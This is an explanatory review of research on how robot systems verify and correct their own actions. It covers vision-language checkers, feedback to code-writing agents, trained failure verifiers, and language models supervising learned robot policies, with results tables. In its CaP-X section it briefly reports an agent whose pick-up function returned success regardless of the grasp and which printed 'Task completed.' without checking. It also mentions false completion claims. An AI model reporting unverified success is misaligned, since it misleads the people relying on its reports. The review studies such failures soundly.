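When HUME failed in the real home, it was typically because the check itself gave a wrong answer. In the burger task, the robot could pick up the fish burger from the fridge and the vision-language model could identify it as chicken. Xiao and colleagues attribute such errors to noisy images or a blocked view. HUME adds confirmed hypotheses to its model of the world, so it would treat the mistake as true for the rest of the task. The robot can then heat the burger, carry it to the coffee table and pass every later check on its location and temperature. Checking still helps,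 because without it the robot might have taken the first burger it found, but nothing later in the task would expose a failure that the check missed here.

The real-robot tests covered five tasks with three trials each. The team repeated failed skills until they worked, and when the robot dropped something, a person restored the scene to the expected result. The tests therefore didn't measure recovery from failed actions. In effect, people checked each action so that the experiment could focus on missing facts.

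### The predicate nobody wrote down

After the robot picks up an apple, PLanAR checks the hand, the apple and the table. These checks would pass even if the arm had knocked over a glass on the way, because no predicate covers the glass. Guo and colleagues list the hand-written predicates among the system's main limitations because designing them takes expert effort.

The goal has the same weakness. In PLanAR the vision-language model translates the instruction into goal predicates, and people judged the resulting plans adequate 92% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash but only 46% with GPT-5.2. If "put the groceries in the fridge" becomes only "the tomato is in the fridge" and "the lettuce is in the fridge", the robot could pass every check while leaving the fridge door open and a loaf of bread behind the toaster.

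HUME can add predicates, but only ones that the instruction names. The robot checks the label if a person asks for something "zero-sugar", but if someone asks for a burger, it has no reason to form a hypothesis about whether the burger has spoiled. HUME also accepts a hypothesis as true without checking it if the language model supplies no condition for the check.

Writing down more predicates would close some of these gaps, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects a true predicate 2% of the time and its errors are independent, it would reject about a third of successful actions when each has twenty predicates to check. Guo and colleagues suggest that models could eventually write and revise the lists, using task descriptions and records of past runs. Those records would help only if a person or another check had noticed failures such as the broken glass.

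## CaP-X: comparing images taken before and after an action

PLanAR's checks come from lists that people wrote in advance, but an agent that controls a robot by writing programs can write its own. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such agents work and which kinds of feedback help them.

The agent receives a task and writes a Python program that calls functions to find objects in camera images, plan grasps and move the arm. The robot runs the program to the end, and the agent then gets feedback and either writes another program or declares the task finished. Nobody resets the scene between programs, so each one starts from whatever the last one left behind.

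The agent can put a check inside the program, for example by having the robot look again after a grasp and retry if the object hasn't moved. This needs no further call to the language model, but the agent has to anticipate the failure. The agent can also check between programs, which lets it respond to failures it didn't expect, but only after the robot has carried out the rest of the program.

A program that runs without errors can still fail at its task. Python reports an error if the program calls a function that doesn't exist, but not if the gripper closes without gripping anything. In one real-robot example, the agent wrote a pick-up function that returned "True" once the arm had finished its movements, whether or not the gripper held a cube. The program used this function to rearrange three cubes, then printed "Task completed." without checking the final stack.

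### The feedback tiers

Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and inserting a peg, with 100 trials per task in each tier. In the single-turn tiers, S1 to S4, the agent writes one program and gets no feedback. In the multi-turn tiers, it can keep correcting its work:

| Tier | Feedback after each program | Functions available |
|---|---|---|
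| M1 | Printed output and error messages | High-level, such as finding a grasp for a named object |
| M2 | The same, plus the current camera image | High-level |
| M3 | Printed output and error messages, plus a written comparison of images | High-level |
| M4 | The same as M3 | Low-level, such as calculating joint angles, with examples of their use |

In M3 and M4, a separate vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, first describes the scene. After each program runs, it describes what has changed since the previous image and judges whether the task is complete. The agent receives only this text, not the images. M4 tests whether the same feedback still helps when the agent has to build its skills from simpler functions.

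Printed output alone (M1) raised success for most models over writing a single program with the same functions (S2). Adding raw images (M2) lowered success below M1. The written comparison (M3) gave the best results on all the tasks and helped both open and closed models. With Gemini 3 Pro writing the programs, M4 beat S2 and could match M3, so feedback made up for M4's lack of ready-made skills.

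Fu and colleagues hypothesize that raw images hurt because models rarely train on computer code together with pictures of a robot carrying it out. But besides using words, M3 differs from M2 by adding a second model, an explicit instruction to compare images and a verdict on the whole task. It also gives every agent the benefit of Gemini 3 Pro's vision, including agents built on weaker models or on models that can't read images. No tier has the programming model itself compare the images before it writes code. The results show that the whole arrangement helps, but not how much of the gain comes from turning images into text.

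The comparison also takes time. In 20 trials of cube stacking with Gemini 3 Pro, the average trial took 20 seconds in S2, 61 in M1 and 114 in M3.

### A correction from printed numbers

In one task, the robot had to take a green cube off a red one and restack them. The agent's first program asked a grasp planner where to grip each cube and used the answers without checking them. The printed output included these positions, in metres from the robot's base and rounded here:

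| Printed item | Position |
|---|---|
| Planned grasp for the red cube | 0.042, 0.086, −0.043 |
| Red cube | 0.687, 0.121, −0.092 |

The planned grasp was about 10 centimetres from the robot's base, but the cube was about 70 centimetres from it. In the comments of its next program, the agent wrote that the grasp "seems completely wrong (close to robot base origin 0,0,0)" and had probably made the robot miss. If a planned grasp was within 20 centimetres of the base, the new program used the cube's position instead and printed "Sampled grasp pose seems invalid. Using object position fallback."

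This agent also received written comparisons of the images, but it cited the printed numbers in its diagnosis. An image could show that the red cube hadn't moved, but not that the grasp planner had returned a point beside the robot's base. The correction covered only the error that had just occurred.

In another trial, the robot closed its gripper on a red cube but failed to lift it. The agent's next program found the cube in the camera's depth image and calculated its average height. The program would count the cube as lifted if that height was above 15 centimetres. Otherwise, it would print "Object appears to be on the table.", open the gripper, move the arm out of the way and try again from a new image.

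This check needs no oracle, but a false alarm could make the robot drop a cube it has grasped successfully. If the program can't find the cube in the camera image, it treats the grasp as failed and opens the gripper, even if the cube is only hidden behind the fingers. The program also ends by printing "Retry finished." without measuring the height again, so the agent needs another check to find out whether the retry worked.

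### Asking for stricter checks

Fu and colleagues combined their most useful methods in a system called CaP-Agent0. It uses M4's feedback and a library of nine functions drawn from earlier successful programs. At each turn it also generates nine candidate responses, uses a vote among them to decide whether to finish, and combines them with a final call to a model. One version divides the candidates equally among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

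One remaining cause of failure was that the agent misjudged whether it had finished. The researchers therefore tried a prompt that told the agent to find explicit evidence for each step and to treat missing evidence as failure:

| Task | Usual prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97% | 94% |
| Stack cubes | 98% | 100% |
| Wipe up a spill | 100% | 98% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% |
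| Restack cubes | 89% | 88% |
| Lift with two arms | 74% | 66% |
| Pass an object between arms | 20% | 12% |
| Average | 68.3% | 65.4% |

Over 700 trials, 100 per task, the stricter prompt produced 20 fewer successes, which could be due to chance. It clearly didn't help, probably because the agent still judged from the same printed output and image descriptions. For comparison, programs that seven of the researchers wrote and debugged themselves succeeded 88.5% of the time.

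### Where CaP-X uses privileged information

Only S1 gives the agent's programs privileged information, namely exact object outlines and positions from the simulator. The researchers included it to separate planning errors from perception errors. In every other tier, the programs have to estimate positions from camera images.

Privileged information also helped during development. The nine library functions came from programs that had succeeded in simulation. The researchers also used S1 to train a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding successful programs. With camera-based perception (S2), training raised its success rate from 25% to 80% at lifting a cube and from 4% to 44% at stacking. On a real arm, with no access to exact positions, the trained model stacked cubes in 19 of 25 trials, compared with 3 before training.

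Some demonstrations on real robots used a person as an oracle. After the robot failed to pick up an apple, someone typed "grasped the apple too high", telling the agent both that it had failed and why. The agent then lowered the grasp and succeeded.

### Failures while the program is still running

A comparison of images comes too late if the robot needs to adjust its movement while it is touching something. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Contact Harness*, re-ran CaP-X with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They used six simulated tasks, four of which depend on controlled contact, and compared it with their own system. Each entry gives successes out of ten runs:

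| Task | CaP-X | CaP-X with a wrist camera | Contact Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Stack cubes | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Insert a tight peg | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Wipe a table | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Write a word | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Tip a box upright against a wall | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All tasks | 23.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |

In this version of CaP-X, the program never reads force, and the agent gets its image comparison only after the program ends. An image can show that a peg is above a hole, but not how hard the peg is pressing on the edge. The typical peak force was 51 newtons, compared with 7 for Contact Harness. A second camera didn't solve this problem, although it may have helped with wiping.

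In Contact Harness, the agent looks at camera images, force readings and touch readings, then gives one short command or a small batch. While the arm moves, ordinary control software discards any part of the movement that would exceed a force limit. The model can't make the fastest corrections itself because, as Shan and colleagues explain, contact can change within tens of milliseconds and the model takes seconds to decide.

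In further tests on the four contact tasks, the full system succeeded in 95% of runs, with excessive force also counted as failure. Success fell to 82.5% when the force readings were hidden from the agent, to 62.5% without the force limit and the arm's ability to yield, and to 42.5% without the written instructions for each task. With those instructions and a single prompt for all connector types, the system also fully inserted real connectors in 136 of 150 trials.

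Some of CaP-X's disadvantage probably comes from the set-up rather than the difficulty of contact. It stacked cubes in only three of ten runs here, whereas CaP-Agent0 had succeeded in 98 of 100 with older models. The re-run used CaP-X's code for real robots and a single fixed camera, without CaP-Agent0's additions.

CaP-X also had help from an oracle. In five tasks, all except writing, the researchers' software told it if it had stopped before completing the task and let it continue. Contact Harness had no such help. Stopping too early therefore can't explain CaP-X's low scores on those five tasks. The benchmark RUIBench addresses the separate question of how program control and step-by-step control affect false completion claims.

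Giving CaP-X the content of Contact Harness's task instructions lowered its success to zero. Shan and colleagues report that the agent became so cautious it used up its limit of 12 programs before making enough progress. Contact Harness's agent used its instructions well and read camera images directly, so raw images don't necessarily handicap a current model.

### How to describe a failure to a programming agent

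*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* varied the feedback while keeping the rest of the system fixed. The agent, Claude Opus 5 in these tests, wrote a program, read a report on practice runs in a simulator and revised the program. The researchers then tested the revised program on scenes the agent hadn't practised on.

The reports contained privileged information because they drew on the simulator's exact state, but the program couldn't read that state or call the simulator's success check. The study differs from CaP-X's multi-turn tiers, where the agent corrects its work during the task.

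More detailed reports helped on average, but not on every task:

| What the report covered | Average of five tasks | Hanging a wrench | Packing syringes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program, before any report | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Each whole attempt | 25% | 7% | 90% |
| Each robot motion | 36% | 45% | 55% |
| Each skill | 52% | 90% | 50% |

When the report covered the attempt to hang the wrench only as a whole, the agent kept changing the final reach, although the error was an earlier misjudgement of where the wrench's ring was. Reports on individual motions could also leave out this error, because they didn't cover perception. The syringe task needed a less detailed report, since the final scene showed the mistake.

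The form of the information also affected success. Agents succeeded 19% of the time when told only the outcome. Adding positions in room coordinates raised this to 30%. Expressing the same facts relative to the objects, such as the gripper's distance from the wrench, raised it to 40%, and labelling functional parts such as the ring raised it to 52%. This fits CaP-X's finding that a useful description can help more than raw data. But these reports were always accurate, while a vision-language model comparing two photographs can be wrong.

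Models also differed in how well they used the same reports. In a separate test with skills written by experts, Claude Opus 5 at its "high" reasoning setting rose from 41% to 81% after two rounds of feedback, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 67% to 77%. GPT-6 Astra rose only from 43% to 48%. These figures count the best result up to that round, so they couldn't fall. Human-written programs scored 82%.

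In another test, agents practised first with exact object positions and then with camera images. They succeeded 52% of the time on average across seven tasks, compared with 46% for agents that practised with images throughout. Success rose from 2% to 86% on a threading task, but fell from 63% to 16% on hanging the wrench. Programs written with exact positions usually contained fewer checks and recovery steps, and the agents often kept that structure after switching to images.

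## Guardian and VEGAS: verifiers trained on examples of failure

PLanAR and CaP-X check a robot's work mostly with general-purpose models that weren't trained specifically to recognise its mistakes. Such training needs examples of both success and failure, but robot datasets contain mostly successes. Collecting failures by running a robot is slow and can be unsafe, and someone then has to label them. Several research groups have therefore created examples of failure from recorded successes.

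### Guardian: turning successes into failures

Guardian (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language model trained to check a robot's work at two points. Before the robot moves, Guardian uses the instruction and an image of the scene to judge whether the plan is right. After each subtask, it compares images from before and after to judge whether the subtask succeeded. It writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

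The team made about 31,000 training examples, split evenly between success and failure. They came from RLBench, a simulator for robot arms, and BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real ones:

| Failure | How the team made it |
|---|---|
| The plan uses the wrong object or destination | A language model changed one element of a correct plan |
| The plan has missing, contradictory or wrongly ordered steps | A program deleted, inserted or swapped steps |
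| A simulated action goes wrong | The team changed the motion so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, took the wrong one or left it in the wrong place |
| A real action doesn't match its instruction | A language model or a simple rule changed the instruction and left the images alone |
| A real action achieves nothing | The team replaced the "after" image with the "before" image |

The last two methods are indirect because a robot's actions can't be changed after they are recorded. The team considered editing the images but judged that current image models make too many physical errors. A recording of an arm putting a spoon in a pot can serve as an example of failure if the instruction is changed to ask for the spoon beside the pot.

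A larger model then wrote a step-by-step explanation for each example, using the object positions and the reason for the failure. Some of this information came from the simulator's hidden state, but Guardian gets only images and text when it runs. It is a fine-tuned version of InternVL3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, on three sets of examples that Guardian hadn't trained on:

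| Test | GPT-4o | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, actions | 80% | 86% |
| RoboFail, plans | 67% | 70% |
| UR5-Fail, actions | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, plans | 85% | 89% |
| RoboVQA, actions | 79% | 85% |

Training on both simulated and real data raised InternVL3-8B's average accuracy from 65% to 78% on RoboFail, from 73% to 83% on UR5-Fail and from 75% to 85% on RoboVQA. Training on the simulated examples alone lowered accuracy on RoboVQA to 66%, and training on the real recordings alone lowered accuracy on UR5-Fail to 68%.

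Guardian rejected 9% of successful actions and accepted 24% of failed ones. If an action works 80% of the time and retries are independent, a verifier with these error rates would raise the chance that an accepted step was done correctly to 94%. The error rates may be optimistic because two of the four test sets used to measure them contain failures made the same way as those in the training data.

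Guardian detected 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes but only 61% of cases where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. It also missed some obvious physical failures. In one UR5-Fail example, the robot failed to grasp a plate, but Guardian classified the grasp as successful.

Pacaud and colleagues had a person trace the model's wrong verdicts to their source. Depending on the test, between 68% and 93% started with a mistaken description of the images, and the rest with faulty reasoning about a correct description. Giving the model each camera view as a separate picture, instead of combining the views into one grid, raised its accuracy in judging actions from 74% to 83%.

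### When an untrained verifier does harm

The team added Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, a system in which a language model plans and a trained policy carries out each subtask. If Guardian rejects a plan or an action, its explanation goes back to the planner as a hint, and the system makes a new plan or repeats the motion. It can retry up to three times.

They tested it on ten simulated tasks and on three tasks with a real UR5 arm: putting food in a box, arranging fruit on coloured plates and stacking cups. In half the real trials, a person disturbed the scene by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one.

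| Verifier | Simulation, 1,000 trials | UR5, undisturbed | UR5, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B, untrained | 49% | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained, without written reasoning | 51% | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 54% | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained verifier helped a lot when people disturbed the scene, but success fell on all three tasks when nobody did. Pacaud and colleagues explain that the verifier was poor at telling success from failure, so it interfered with a robot that was doing well. A drop of six successes in 60 could be due to chance, but the condition for useful revision predicts this pattern.

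A rough calculation shows why. It assumes that each verifier rescued a fixed share of the trials that would have failed without it, and spoiled a fixed share of those that would have succeeded, whether or not anyone disturbed the scene. The totals then imply that the untrained verifier rescued about 40% and spoiled about 48%. Those rates help if 51 of 60 trials would fail without a verifier, but not if only 26 would. For Guardian, the same calculation gives 60% rescued and 16% spoiled, which helps in both conditions.

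### VEGAS: choosing among possible actions

Guardian can reject an action only after the robot has tried it. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) describes VEGAS, in which the robot's policy proposes several next actions and a trained verifier picks one before the robot moves. The verifier judges one action at a time, with a new camera image at each step, whereas the plan critics discussed earlier judged a whole plan from a written description.

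The training failures are fictional. The researchers took about 4,500 successful runs from one benchmark and 6,500 from another, and asked OpenAI's o3 to rewrite each run so that the robot made a believable mistake without realizing it, such as fetching an orange instead of an apple. In one rewritten run, the robot is told to put a glass vase on a table, but it looks for a wine bottle because a bottle "can double as a vase".

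o3 also judged every action in the original and rewritten runs and explained each verdict. The team used equal numbers of right and wrong actions to train a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The policy was the same model trained on the successful runs.

The labels are therefore o3's judgments, and some are debatable. When the robot with the wine bottle looks for a table, o3 marks the action as wrong because the robot is holding the wrong object. In another story, the robot has confused a cleanser with a bowl, but o3 marks its trip to the kitchen counter as right because the cleanser might be there too.

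At each step, the policy proposes N = 16 actions, each with its reasoning. The verifier judges every proposal M = 5 times. If v(n, m) is 1 when verdict m on action n is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", the action's score is

σ(n) = (1/M) Σ_m v(n, m)

The robot carries out the action with the highest score. An action that gets four "yes" verdicts out of five scores 0.8 and ranks above one that gets three. This takes 96 model calls per step, but most can run at the same time, so a step takes about 8 seconds instead of 3.

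Singhi and colleagues tested VEGAS on two sets of simulated household tasks, LangR with 800 instructions and EB-ALFRED with 300. The LangR instructions differ from the training tasks in wording or structure, for example by calling a banana "a yellow curved fruit".

| Method | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 65% | 44% |
| With an untrained verifier | 64% | 44% |
| With the trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

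Sampling more actions therefore helped only once the verifier could tell which ones were good. The largest gain, from 64% to 82%, came on tasks with three objects to move, after training on tasks with only two. But success fell from 48% to 41% on EB-ALFRED tasks that identify objects by their appearance. The small verifier also helped much larger policies that it hadn't trained with. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%.

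The rule always picks one of the proposals, even if all of them are bad. On LangR, o3 judged that 89% of sets of ten proposals contained at least one right action. In the remaining cases, a verifier would do best to reject every proposal and ask for more, but VEGAS cannot do this.

Removing the verifier's camera image also had little effect. The LangR result stayed at 71%, and the EB-ALFRED result fell from 49% to 47.5%. Singhi and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy's written reasoning already describes the scene. If so, the verifier may repeat the policy's mistakes about the scene, as plan critics do.

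The tests also leave out physical mishaps. The policy had to judge from images whether its last action had worked, but the researchers assumed an "oracle low-level policy" that carries out any chosen action whose preconditions are met. The results therefore don't show whether VEGAS, which can stop a robot from fetching the wrong fruit, can also deal with a fruit that slips from the gripper.

Other researchers apply the same idea to finer movements. A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions, usually a short sequence at a time. *DiVeR* (2026) uses a learned verifier to pick the best of several such sequences. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) also rewords the instruction in several ways. It picks the wording whose proposed motions score best on average, then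 the best motion for that wording. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains its verifier on the outcomes of a policy's own earlier attempts instead of manufactured failures.

### CycleVLA: predicting a failure and backing up

In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained their system only on successes. They used a language model to divide recorded demonstrations into subtasks, and trained a VLA to output two extra numbers with each motion, one for how far through the subtask it is and one for whether it should stop.

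When the policy estimates that a subtask is 90% complete, the system sends GPT-5.2 one image from a fixed camera and one from the robot's wrist, and asks whether the subtask will succeed. If GPT-5.2 predicts failure, it names an earlier subtask to return to, and the arm plays its recorded movements backwards to the start of that subtask. This restores the arm's position but not the scene, so a dropped grape stays where it fell and the policy has to find it again. After three retries of a subtask, the robot moves on regardless.

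For each retry, the policy generates N = 8 possible motion sequences, and the system picks the one closest on average to all the others:

a* = argmin over i of (1/N) Σ_j d(a_i, a_j)

Here d measures the distance between two planned gripper paths. The method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, comes from machine translation. It needs no verifier because it assumes that a policy trained on successful demonstrations will produce good motions more consistently than bad ones. The method can't help if the policy's most typical motion is wrong, whereas VEGAS can choose an unusual action if the verifier scores it highly.

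On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, correction raised one trained policy's success rate from 89.3% to 95.3%. With π0.5, a stronger VLA, the full system reached 86.0% on a harder version of the benchmark with changed cameras, lighting and layouts, compared with 65.0% for ordinary π0.5. Some of that gain may come from CycleVLA's extra training on subtasks, since the comparison doesn't include the retrained policy with correction switched off.

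On a real arm, correction raised the number of successes from 36 to 41 in 45 trials. Ma and colleagues then caused a failure in every trial, for example by swapping a grape for an eggplant just before the gripper closed. The robot recovered about 80% of the time.

Two further tests on LIBERO show how much the failure predictions contributed. In the first, the team ended an episode as soon as GPT-5.2 predicted a failure. Success fell from 89.3% to 79.7%. Correct predictions could not have caused this drop, because those episodes would have failed anyway, so GPT-5.2 raised a false alarm in about 11% of the episodes that would have succeeded. Ma and colleagues think the model tends to confirm a failure when asked to look for one. In the full system these false alarms did limited harm, because the robot could usually repeat the subtask.

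In the second test, the team removed the failure predictions and used the consensus rule at the start and at every subtask transition. The success rate was 96.9%, compared with 95.3% for the full system, but computation took about 2.2 times as long. In LIBERO at least, predicting failure mainly saved time by showing when extra sampling was worthwhile.

CycleVLA also had an oracle in simulation. The loop ended when the simulator signaled that the task was done, so the robot never had to decide when to stop and couldn't undo a finished task by retrying. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that backing up works only if the robot can reverse what it did, so it wouldn't work after an action like cracking an egg.

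### Embodied-Corrector: learning the repair as well

Guardian and CycleVLA can detect problems, but they leave the repair to general-purpose planners or existing policies. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Embodied-Corrector, to propose the repair as well. After each subtask, the model judges whether it succeeded, identifies the cause of any failure, decides whether to repeat the subtask or move on, and writes detailed instructions for the next attempt.

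To make the training data, the team copied a simulator's state just before a subtask in a successful run. They changed one thing, such as the grasp angle, when the gripper closed or how far a drawer was open, and reran the subtask. They kept the run only if it failed, the failure was visible in the images or command log, and the robot could still recover. They then ran a repair from the failed state, and a language model described it. The final dataset came from 148,415 runs.

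These runs show the physical consequences of each mistake, which Guardian's edited recordings do not. If the gripper closes too late, it may knock an onion across the sink, and the robot has to start its repair with the onion in its new position.

The model first learned to write repairs from correct diagnoses. But in use it has only its own diagnosis, which may be wrong. A second stage of training therefore taught it, in effect, to write the plan it would have written with the correct diagnosis. For each word of a repair plan, this stage compared the word's probability given the correct diagnosis with its probability given the model's own. Training made the word more likely if the first probability was higher and less likely if it was lower, with weaker corrections where the model was already unsure.

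The test below used new runs with the same seven kinds of change as the training data. Each entry gives the scores for navigation and then for handling objects:

| Question | GPT-5.5 | Embodied-Corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Did the subtask succeed? | 53%, 58% | 80%, 81% |
| What caused the failure? | 40%, 43% | 58%, 55% |
| Repeat it or move on? | 73%, 65% | 73%, 65% |
| How should the robot do it? | 39%, 41% | 72%, 64% |

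The trained model wrote the right detailed plan more often than it named the right cause. This may be because one repair, such as approaching the object again from a better angle, can fix several kinds of failure.

Pan and colleagues also had Embodied-Corrector advise GPT-5.5, which wrote programs for simulated robots. Across ten test conditions, GPT-5.5 succeeded an average of 65% of the time when it corrected its own programs, 55% with an untrained corrector and 69% with Embodied-Corrector. The reported gain of 13.9 percentage points is over the untrained corrector, and the gain over GPT-5.5's own corrections is under four points.

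When the model broke long kitchen tasks into short instructions for π0.5, success rose from 7.1% to 12.5% on familiar tasks and from 1.2% to 7.3% on new ones. Success fell on short tasks, and Pan and colleagues suggest this was because rewording an instruction the policy already understood only introduced mistakes.

On a real arm with five tabletop tasks, the corrector raised success from 45% to 62% with π0.5 and from 51% to 70% with LingBot-VLA, another VLA. Each figure comes from 100 trials, with up to ten corrections per trial and no resetting of the scene. The corrector used camera images, the robot's state and a record of its commands, but had no access to success labels. The comparison doesn't include a robot that repeated its instruction up to ten times, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

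### Do manufactured failures resemble real ones?

Pacaud and colleagues checked this by labelling failures that 3D-LOTUS++ had produced on its own in 92 simulated tasks. The mix of failure types was similar to the one they had manufactured. This suggests they chose the right categories, but a manufactured missed grasp may look different from a natural one, and all the natural failures took place in a simulator.

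UR5-Fail offers a more direct comparison. Its failed actions came from a real robot's own mistakes, while its faulty plans came from the same process as Guardian's training data. Guardian beat GPT-4o on the plans but only matched it on the actions.

Guardian did worse in *FailBench*, where three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Its balanced accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. In all five cases that allowed a direct comparison, a model trained to detect robot failures did worse than the model it was built from. The images Guardian received may partly explain its low score, because it works best with several camera views from before and after a single subtask, while most *FailBench* recordings show a whole attempt from one camera.

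*FailBench* also suggests that manufacturing a failure can leave a trace, and that a detector may learn to recognise the trace instead of the failure. One of Guardian's methods for manufacturing failures leaves an obvious trace. In the real recordings where an action "achieves nothing", the images before and after are identical. A robot that tries and fails to pick up a tomato will usually have moved its arm, so the two images will differ. Guardian caught 96% of the no-progress failures in its own tests, and recognising identical images may have helped.

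Manufactured sets can also leave out the hardest cases. Embodied-Corrector's training data excludes failures that are visible only in the simulator's hidden state, which is reasonable because a model can't learn to detect what the images don't show. But *FailBench*'s examples of ordinary failures include a peg that stops just short of its hole and a gripper that closes without quite touching the object. Both depend on fine contact, which detectors judge worst.

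The mistakes written for VEGAS need to resemble a policy's bad decisions, not its physical accidents. The best evidence that they do is that the verifier improved policies from other model families, whose mistakes it had never trained on.

A more recent method, *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026), starts from real failures. It takes the robot's motion from a recorded failure and the scene from a recorded success, then uses a video model to generate what would happen if the robot made that motion in that scene. The robot has two arms and moves reels of electronic parts. In one real recording, a reel falls outside its bin. In the generated video, a blue reel from another recording falls onto the table.

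The same motion can have a different result in a new scene, so the labels describe what the video shows. Of the 75 generated failures used for training, 69 were of the intended kind and six were of a different kind. Human reviewers also removed unsuitable videos.

A detector trained on 66 real recordings found 28 of 36 real failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 successful runs. With the 75 generated clips added to its training data, it found 33 of the failures and raised no false alarms. The test recordings came from a separate session with the same robot and task, so the results don't show whether the detector would work on a different task.

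## Claude and Gemini as supervisors of learned robot policies

A VLA takes a new camera image before each short stretch of motion, but it does not check whether the task is going well. *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when an object slips from the gripper, the arm may carry on and make the placing motion with nothing in its grip, because the demonstrations the policy learned from contain few such slips.

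One remedy is to have a general model such as Claude or Gemini supervise the VLA. The VLA still moves the arm, but the supervisor decides whether to accept its actions, change them or have it try again. The supervisor can step in before every motion, between subtasks or only after the VLA has attempted the whole task. How often it steps in largely determines how much harm the supervisor's mistakes can do.

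### Approving every motion

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic in which a language model with no robotics training supervised MolmoAct, an open VLA. At each step, MolmoAct proposed seven numbers that set how the robot's hand should move and turn and what the gripper should do. The language model could pass the numbers on, edit them or replace them with its own.

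The team used 40 simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO that MolmoAct had already learned, such as putting a plate on the stove, with five runs of each task per model. Without MolmoAct, the best language model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of its runs. Every language model did far better with MolmoAct's proposals, but still worse than MolmoAct alone.

A supervisor that forwarded every proposal unchanged would have matched MolmoAct alone, apart from any effect of the delay, so most of the loss must have come from the supervisors' own changes. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often overrode MolmoAct when deferring would have worked.

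Even a small error rate can do a lot of damage because a task takes hundreds of commands. If a supervisor wrongly changes 1% of good proposals, about 87% of 200-step runs will contain at least one wrong change. The arm can recover from many of these changes, but each one may put it in a position that was rare in MolmoAct's training data.

Berman and colleagues then made three new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. MolmoAct completed none of them in baseline trials without a supervisor. It did better with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 supervising, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Each model had 36 trials, so one success raises its success rate by almost three percentage points. The team describes the overall benefit as small.

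This fits the condition for useful revision, because a policy that never succeeds has no successful runs for a supervisor to spoil, and even one added success is a gain. The results on the three new tasks therefore show that the strongest models can sometimes contribute something the policy lacks, but they can't show whether these models intervene at the right times.

### The follow rate

To find out whether the supervisors interfered at the right times, the team measured how often each one followed MolmoAct. A step counts as followed if the language model passes on all seven of MolmoAct's numbers unchanged, and as a deviation otherwise.

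A high follow rate on familiar tasks may mean that the supervisor recognised good proposals, or that it passes on whatever it receives. Comparing this rate with the rate on new tasks distinguishes these explanations, because a supervisor with good judgement should follow the policy less often when the policy is failing.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 followed MolmoAct more than any other model on the familiar tasks and much less on the new ones. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 followed it at roughly the same rate on both, which Berman and colleagues call largely indiscriminate. On the new tasks, these older models deferred to it more than their successors did and achieved less. GPT-5.4 also kept following MolmoAct fairly closely on the new tasks, although it had followed it less than the Claude models did on the familiar ones.

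The follow rate doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms, since it records only whether the supervisor made a change, not whether the change was right. It also counts a change in the last decimal place the same as a complete reversal of the motion. A policy that fails at a task may still make many sensible movements, so the ideal follow rate on the new tasks isn't zero.

Recognising a bad proposal was also easier than replacing it with a good one. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all deferred much less on the new tasks, but they often couldn't correct the failures they recognised. CAPE's language model, by contrast, could repair a plan but needed something else to report the error first.

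### Noticing an incomplete turn

The same report also tests self-correction in navigation. Here the learned policy was a gait controller for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The language model received images from a forward-facing camera and sent the controller forward, sideways and turning speeds. The controller kept the robot upright, so the language model only had to navigate.

In one of the eleven tasks, the model ordered a turn, but the robot didn't turn far enough. The model had to notice this from the next image and correct it. Opus 4.7 scored 24 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on this task. In another task, invisible walls blocked the direct path to a visible goal, and Opus 4.7 scored 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

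Berman and colleagues interpret this as better self-correction combined with weaker replanning around obstacles that the model can't see. The two tasks do require different skills. After an incomplete turn, the camera image doesn't match what the command should have produced, and the model can fix the error by turning a little more. When an invisible wall stops the robot, the camera still shows a clear path, so the model has to infer from the lack of progress that something is in the way, then give up the obvious route.

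The numbers are less certain than the interpretation because each model had 100 trials per condition, apparently spread over all eleven tasks, which would leave about nine per task. A 12-point difference on a single task would then amount to about one run, and a 24-point difference to about two. The comparison also uses each model's best-performing reasoning setting.

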